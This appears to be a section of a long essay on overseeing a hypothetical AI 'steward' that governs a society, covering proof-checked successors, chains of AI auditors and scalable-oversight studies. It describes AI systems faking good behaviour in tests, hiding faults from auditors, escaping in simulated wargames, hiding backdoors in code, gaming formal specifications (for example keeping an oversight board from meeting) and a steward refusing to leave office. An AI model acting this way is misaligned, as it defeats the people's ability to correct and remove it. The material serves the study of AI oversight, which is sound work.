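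A second answer, parametric polymorphism, avoids the descent by using an unspecified number κ. The agent proves that its plans are safe for κ more steps, and its rules let it rely on its successor's proofs for κ − 1 steps. Because κ has no fixed value, every generation can use the same axioms. The guarantee therefore covers an unstated number of steps instead of all time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) instead replaces proof with probabilities that a reasoner keeps revising. The reasoner comes to trust its own future estimates, but only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. This is not enough for a steward, which has to be right about its first successor.

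If people check the proofs with a fixed kernel, part of the obstacle disappears. The kernel can check a proof that the new version still enforces the spending limit, because this doesn't depend on what the new version will later conclude. The obstacle remains for a property such as "decides wisely in a crisis", where the proof would have to show that the new version's future reasoning is sound.

### The specification gap

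Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a theorem follows from its axioms. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one they wanted.

This was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement existed well before the proof, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that produced it. The statement is one sentence long: wherever the zeta function equals zero, leaving aside the negative even integers and 1, the real part of the input is one half.

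Even that sentence leaves room for a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one. If that value had been zero and the authors had forgotten to exclude 1, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. In other theorems, a similar slip can make a hard claim trivially true. Lean users discussed this danger before the Riemann proof appeared. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), one participant urged the community to think seriously about how it specifies target theorems, and another recalled how quickly people had found ways to cheat a proposed system for rewarding verified proofs.

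A steward's duties are much harder to state. Even a fairly simple one, such as "The steward stops within a minute of an authorized order", needs formal definitions of "steward", "stops" and "authorized". If the steward has delegated its work to other programs, they may carry on after it stops. The proof would also concern a mathematical model in which an order is a signal on a particular channel, so the guarantee could fail if somebody cut the cable.

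A statement can also be true for an unwelcome reason. "Every decree that the oversight board rejects lapses within a day" is true if the board never meets, because it then rejects nothing. A steward searching for changes that are useful and easy to prove could, without any bad aims, find one that keeps the board from meeting. The proof would be valid, so checking it would not reveal the problem, even with a second kernel.

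Nobody has an agreed formal statement of good values to use as the theorem, which is also why no runtime monitor could check a steward's benevolence. Mathematicians, by contrast, had 167 years to settle what the Riemann hypothesis means, and they all wanted to know the same thing. A more promising approach is to formalize a procedure. For example, the steward might have to prove that each new version still refuses any change to its goals without the legislature's cryptographic signature. A proof kernel could check this, at least for the code that handles the signature. But the proof would not rule out the steward persuading the legislators to sign.

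## Auditing by other AI systems and by chains of successors

A proof can show that a steward still needs the legislature's signature to change its goals, but not that it governs well. People may eventually lose the ability to judge how well it governs. One answer is to let AI systems that people already trust judge this for them. These systems would audit the steward and examine any more capable system before it took over. Each generation would certify the next, so people would have to judge only the first themselves.

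### Passing the buck

AI safety researchers have developed this proposal mainly for AI companies, and some of them call it "passing the buck". If a company's AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, they do about twenty years of one person's full-time work every day. An employee may still have to press an "approve" button, but nobody could read that much, so the company would in effect have passed the buck already.

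A company could also deliberately give one trusted system the whole remaining job of making advanced AI safe, or ask it only to build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same. More cautiously, it could ask the system for advice on whether it is ready for either job. For a steward with a thirty-year term, the chain of successors matters most, because AI will go through many generations in that time.

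Proponents claim only that a handover can be safer than keeping human overseers, who can leak secrets, collude with a bad system or become inattentive after too many false alarms. On this view, a handover improves safety if the AI overseers are better than people at every part of the job and also more trustworthy. A developer can test ability fairly directly, for instance by leaving a year of safety research out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness means that the system behaves in real work as it did in tests, which is hard to establish if the system can recognize a test.

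The argument that trust can pass down a chain goes roughly like this:

1. The first generation behaves at least as safely as human experts in demanding tests.
2. It is not faking, which would mean behaving well only to get through the tests.
3. Its first real tasks resemble the tests, so its good behaviour carries over.
4. Behaving well includes looking for faults in itself, its peers and its successor, and making the tests harder as the work gets harder.
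5. Each successor is only slightly more capable, so the same reasoning applies to the next handover.

Much depends on the last step. Tests on three-month projects are reasonable evidence about six-month projects but provide little evidence about decades of government. If every jump is small, no generation has to judge something very different from what it has already seen.

Critics expect small errors to build up from each system to its successor. Proponents compare a trustworthy system to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push and goes over the edge only after a large one. They argue that a system that is still mostly sound will notice a small fault and repair it, but they admit they don't know whether real systems behave this way.

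Another criticism is that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones will train the first generation to produce arguments that appeal to them. Proponents would instead train that generation to revise its views as careful people do when they have more time and evidence. The trainers would have to recognize good reasoning even when they disliked its conclusions. That seems achievable in fields where experiments can settle disputes, but much less so in politics.

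It is also unclear what a developer should do after catching a system faking. Training against the detector may only teach the system to hide better. A developer could keep some detectors out of training and use them only to choose between training methods, which should keep them reliable for longer. Skeptics answer that repeated selection still favors systems that fool the detector, and that nobody would know when this had happened.

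The most important criticism for a steward is that an AI that is honest in every test might still reason poorly about moral questions nobody has faced before, just as a kind and honest musician might run an economy badly. Proponents reply that AI systems doing research only have to follow instructions and can leave such questions to people. That reply doesn't work for a steward, whose job includes those questions.

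### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each handover preserves trustworthiness with probability 0.99, independently of the others. After fifty handovers, the probability that the current system is still trustworthy is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To reach 0.95 instead, each handover would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express this kind of decline as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each handover fails with probability p and handovers come τ years apart, the half-life is

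τ · ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If p = 0.01, the half-life is 69 handovers. A society that replaced its steward every year would reach it after 69 years, and one that replaced its steward every month would reach it in under six years.

A chain of successors is safer if somebody can catch a bad handover and restore the last good version. Suppose a check after each handover catches half of the faults present.

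| What happens to faults | Chance that the system is trustworthy after fifty handovers |
|---|---|
| Nobody catches them | 0.61 |
| Half are caught at once, and the rest are permanent | 0.78 |
| Half of all remaining faults are caught after every handover | 0.99 |

Faults could become permanent in a chain of successors if an untrustworthy generation disables the check, or if the faults keep passing it, as in the first section's toy model. The check therefore has to stay outside the chain's control and have different blind spots from the systems in the chain. Neither condition is met when each generation is audited only by the one before it.

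Making the jumps smaller also means making more of them, and whether this makes the chain much safer depends on how risk grows with the size of a jump. Suppose one big jump would fail 20% of the time. If risk is proportional to size, ten jumps a tenth as large fail 2% of the time each, and the chain still fails about 18% of the time. If risk grows with the square of the size, each small jump fails 0.2% of the time and the chain fails about 2% of the time. The ball-in-the-bowl analogy in effect assumes that risk grows roughly with the square of the size.

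### How weaker judges have done against stronger systems

Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with games between a "Guard", which has to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They had language models of different abilities play both sides, then rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, the system chess players use. The Guard's expected chance of winning is

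1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two players' scores in that game. For general ability they used a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who must identify that player. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question before a weaker judge. In Backdoor Code, one player, Houdini, hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and another, the Guard, inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

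Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points higher in general capability, if overseers could use intermediate models and chose the best number of steps.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%.

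In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more capable models improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more because the more capable ones produced more working backdoors, though they did not hide them any better.

The Elo formula also shows when it helps to use a chain of small jumps, every one of which has to succeed. The next table applies the formula to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles.

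| Steps | Guard and Houdini evenly matched at equal ability | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even contest, splitting the gap into smaller steps makes things worse, because each extra step is another game that the Guard will probably lose. Small jumps help only when the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, and even then too many steps cancel that advantage. The proposal to pass the buck therefore also needs a form of inspection that favors the overseer.

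These rates are far below the 0.99 in the illustration, but they measure something different, because Houdini always tries to win, whereas most successors might be honest. Even if an auditor catches only 10% of bad successors, a handover will fail just 1% of the time when about 1.1% of successors are bad to begin with, and less often when fewer are. A chain with weak auditors therefore depends almost entirely on how reliably developers can train good successors.

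The games were also simple, and the players included GPT-4o, which is now old. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave instead of training them to. They tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains, but real steps might depend on one another, which could make errors compound or cancel.

### Judging the judges' arguments

If a steward's decision is too complicated to judge, people might be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 32 university graduates in China. Participants answered some multiple-choice questions directly. For a second set, they read two people's answers and reasoning, critiqued them and chose their own answer. For a third set, they critiqued two such critiques and again chose their own answer.

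On high school math, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% for a third level of critique. Accuracy rose on the other four tasks too, and people generally became more confident.

Each level of critique also takes more labor, so Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. In math, the best majority vote scored 87%, four points below critiques of critiques. On the other tasks the advantage was zero to two points, and with 64 questions per task, one question is worth 1.6 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking more people.

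In the next experiment, people judged a model that was better than they were. On the hardest math questions, people scored 44% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People scored 69% when they criticized the model's answers, 70% when they judged its critiques of its own answers, and 66% when they went one level further. The results for English reading were similar but less consistent.

This is encouraging, since people who couldn't match the model could still improve on it a little. But Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. That made sense for their purpose, though a steward's overseers would worry most about the questions it always gets wrong.

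When models criticized other outputs of the same model, with no people involved, the extra levels mostly failed to improve on the original answers.

### AI agents that look for planted faults

Developers already use AI agents as auditors. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), such agents helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well auditing agents work by planting faults for them to find.

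Researchers gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each, from a list of 14, and trained them not to admit it. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

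The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings of text, which the suspect model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some faults but did worse overall.

Results depended heavily on how the models had acquired the fault. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51% of faults in the easiest group, where the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. In the hardest group, where the models had learned from example conversations and been trained with a stricter method not to confess, the agent found 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

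Sometimes a tool made the auditing agent perform worse. Honesty steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more truthful, led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often ignored useful tools, or found the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

A society that relied on Haiku 4.5 as its auditor today would miss most of the faults in the hardest group, even with ten guesses per audit. More capable auditors would presumably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually in training.

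### When the auditors share the fault

The usual remedy for an unreliable auditor is to hire a second one. If two auditors each miss a share q of faults, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With q = 10%, two independent auditors together miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second auditor adds nothing.

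AI auditors' errors are likely to be highly correlated. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and a company that builds both the steward and its auditor may put the same mistake into each. An auditor that has picked up the steward's flawed value will not report it as a problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this failure would look like success, because in their economic model, using AI to check AI increases the amount of work that counts as verified, while the systems' alignment may be getting worse.

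Catalini and colleagues assume the correlation instead of measuring it. Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring it in experiments where they recorded how often a model reached the right answer after reading two of its own attempts.

| Attempts the critic read | Qwen2.5-14B right | Gemma 2 9B right |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 98.4% | 64.3% |
| One correct, one wrong | 55.5% | 42.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 13.6% |

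When both attempts were wrong, Qwen almost never recovered. Further levels of critique didn't help, and Gemma's recovery rate fell to 2.7% by the third level. This is partly because the questions a model gets wrong twice are hard. These were also small models judging themselves, so the figures don't show how a critic from another company would do. But if a steward's auditor were a copy of the steward, it too would be a model judging itself.

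*ANCHOR* reports that existing AI auditors, when they have to play a malicious user, either refuse or fail to elicit harmful behaviour from the model they are testing, so estimates of catastrophic risk come out too low. The refusals presumably come from the auditors' own safety training.

The simplest reply is to use auditors built by different companies on different data. *AuditBench* suggests that variety helps, though it varied the auditor's tools rather than the auditor. When the auditing agent could read test conversations staged by Petri, another automated auditor, it identified models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. An overseer who ran separate audits with and without the Petri conversations would cover both faults fairly well. Auditors from different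 companies may still make the same errors, so someone would have to measure how often they miss the same things.

A frozen earlier version can serve as a reference auditor, much as an auditor of updates can keep a copy of the model first certified. It won't have any fault that entered the chain after it was frozen, but it keeps all its earlier faults and becomes less capable relative to each new generation. If each generation gains 100 Elo points and the contest between auditor and audited model is otherwise even, the frozen version wins 36% of the time against the next generation, 9% against the fourth after it, and 1% against the eighth.

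Overseers can also audit the auditors by planting faults, and could estimate ρ directly by counting the faults that two auditors both miss. The wrong set of planted faults would be misleading, since an auditor tested only on the easier models would look more than twice as good (51% versus 22%). Overseers can plant only faults that they or their AI systems have thought of.

Some proponents of passing the buck would build these tests into the agents' daily work. Agents would regularly send each other fake attacks that look just like real ones, so an agent that stopped reporting attacks would soon be caught. No agent could safely misbehave unless several others did so at about the same time. Proponents compare this to a dictatorship that survives for years although nearly everyone hates it, because nobody can be sure that the others will rebel too. But copies of one model could predict each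 other's behavior much more easily than people can.

### Whether AI should watch AI

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks people should aim for something less ambitious than a safe superintelligence. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he describes the "much easier" goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on the harder problem. Leike pursued a similar plan at OpenAI in 2023, arguing that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

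The goal is easier because people can still judge research at their own level. Leike has also said leading models are becoming more aligned with each generation, though he concedes the field is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman.

Seth Herd of the Astera Institute, also interviewed by Transformer, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same record. He thinks good behaviour in a limited assistant role is very little evidence of how a system will behave when it works far more independently. Herd worries less about lying than about models that fool themselves, and then their users, because they are better at sounding right than at being right. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks training is one cause, because it can punish a model for pointing out problems in its own work. Models that help train their successors could pass such habits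 on, and an instruction to check work carefully might gradually become a habit of making work look carefully checked.

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who favors automating alignment research, acknowledges that AI systems with enough ability and power to help substantially with that research could also disempower humanity, so developers need a good deal of alignment before they start. There is no agreement on how much is enough, and the researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public test of whether a model is ready to do safety research independently.

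Greenblatt argues for going ahead anyway because, if AI progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". That may well be right for a company in a race, but a society choosing a steward can more easily wait, so it should probably demand better evidence than a company under pressure would accept. Leike's easier goal is still the more sensible place to start. But if it succeeds, it will produce a good researcher, and people will have to find out separately whether that researcher can judge a government.

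### Who may revoke the mandate

Even a perfect auditor would only tell a society whether its steward was doing well. *Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing over trust from handing over decision-making, and notes that people can do one without the other. One reply to it adds that people might be confident that their AI systems won't lie or disobey, and still reasonably refuse to let them decide everything. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deferring fully on some tasks while keeping control over others. A society could defer to AI auditors about what the steward had done and still decide for itself what to do next.

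That decision might become meaningless if, as Rost argues, the separate checks on a far more capable steward fail together because they all need overseers who can judge it. Elected politicians can't fully follow a central bank either, but if its published minutes are obscure, they can still question its governor or replace its leaders. With a steward, they might not know what to ask or when to replace it, and only the steward might be able to tell whether the measures of its performance were any good.

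An AI auditor could supply the missing ability, but every check would then depend on the auditor, because it would summarize the steward's reasoning, suggest questions for the legislature to ask and advise on whether to replace the steward. If the auditor were wrong, or shared the steward's fault, the checks would again fail together.

According to Rost, the strongest defense of such a steward is that it might produce better results. But people would need their own way to judge those results and to notice when they got worse. Rost also thinks that a formal right to override a steward isn't enough if nobody can use it in practice, and that using it must not require more ability than its holders have.

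Rome had a similar arrangement for emergencies. It could appoint a dictator with full powers for up to six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The term limit worked without anyone having to prove that the dictator had governed badly, and a steward's mandate could likewise lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Rost's specification includes periodic renewal. But a Roman dictator was only somewhat more able than his fellow citizens, who could punish him for staying too long. A steward that refused to leave might face no such pressure. Even a steward willing to leave could become so useful that legislators legally renewed its mandate every time and kept adding to its powers.

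Rost suggests that several highly capable systems with different objectives might check one another, which would at least avoid a single point of failure. The society would then need a rule for handling disagreements, since people who can't judge any of the systems can't settle the dispute on its merits. Suppose two auditors each wrongly condemn a good steward in 1% of yearly audits. If either one can end the mandate, a good steward has about a 45% chance of losing it within thirty years. If both must agree, a bad steward can keep the mandate by deceiving only one of them.
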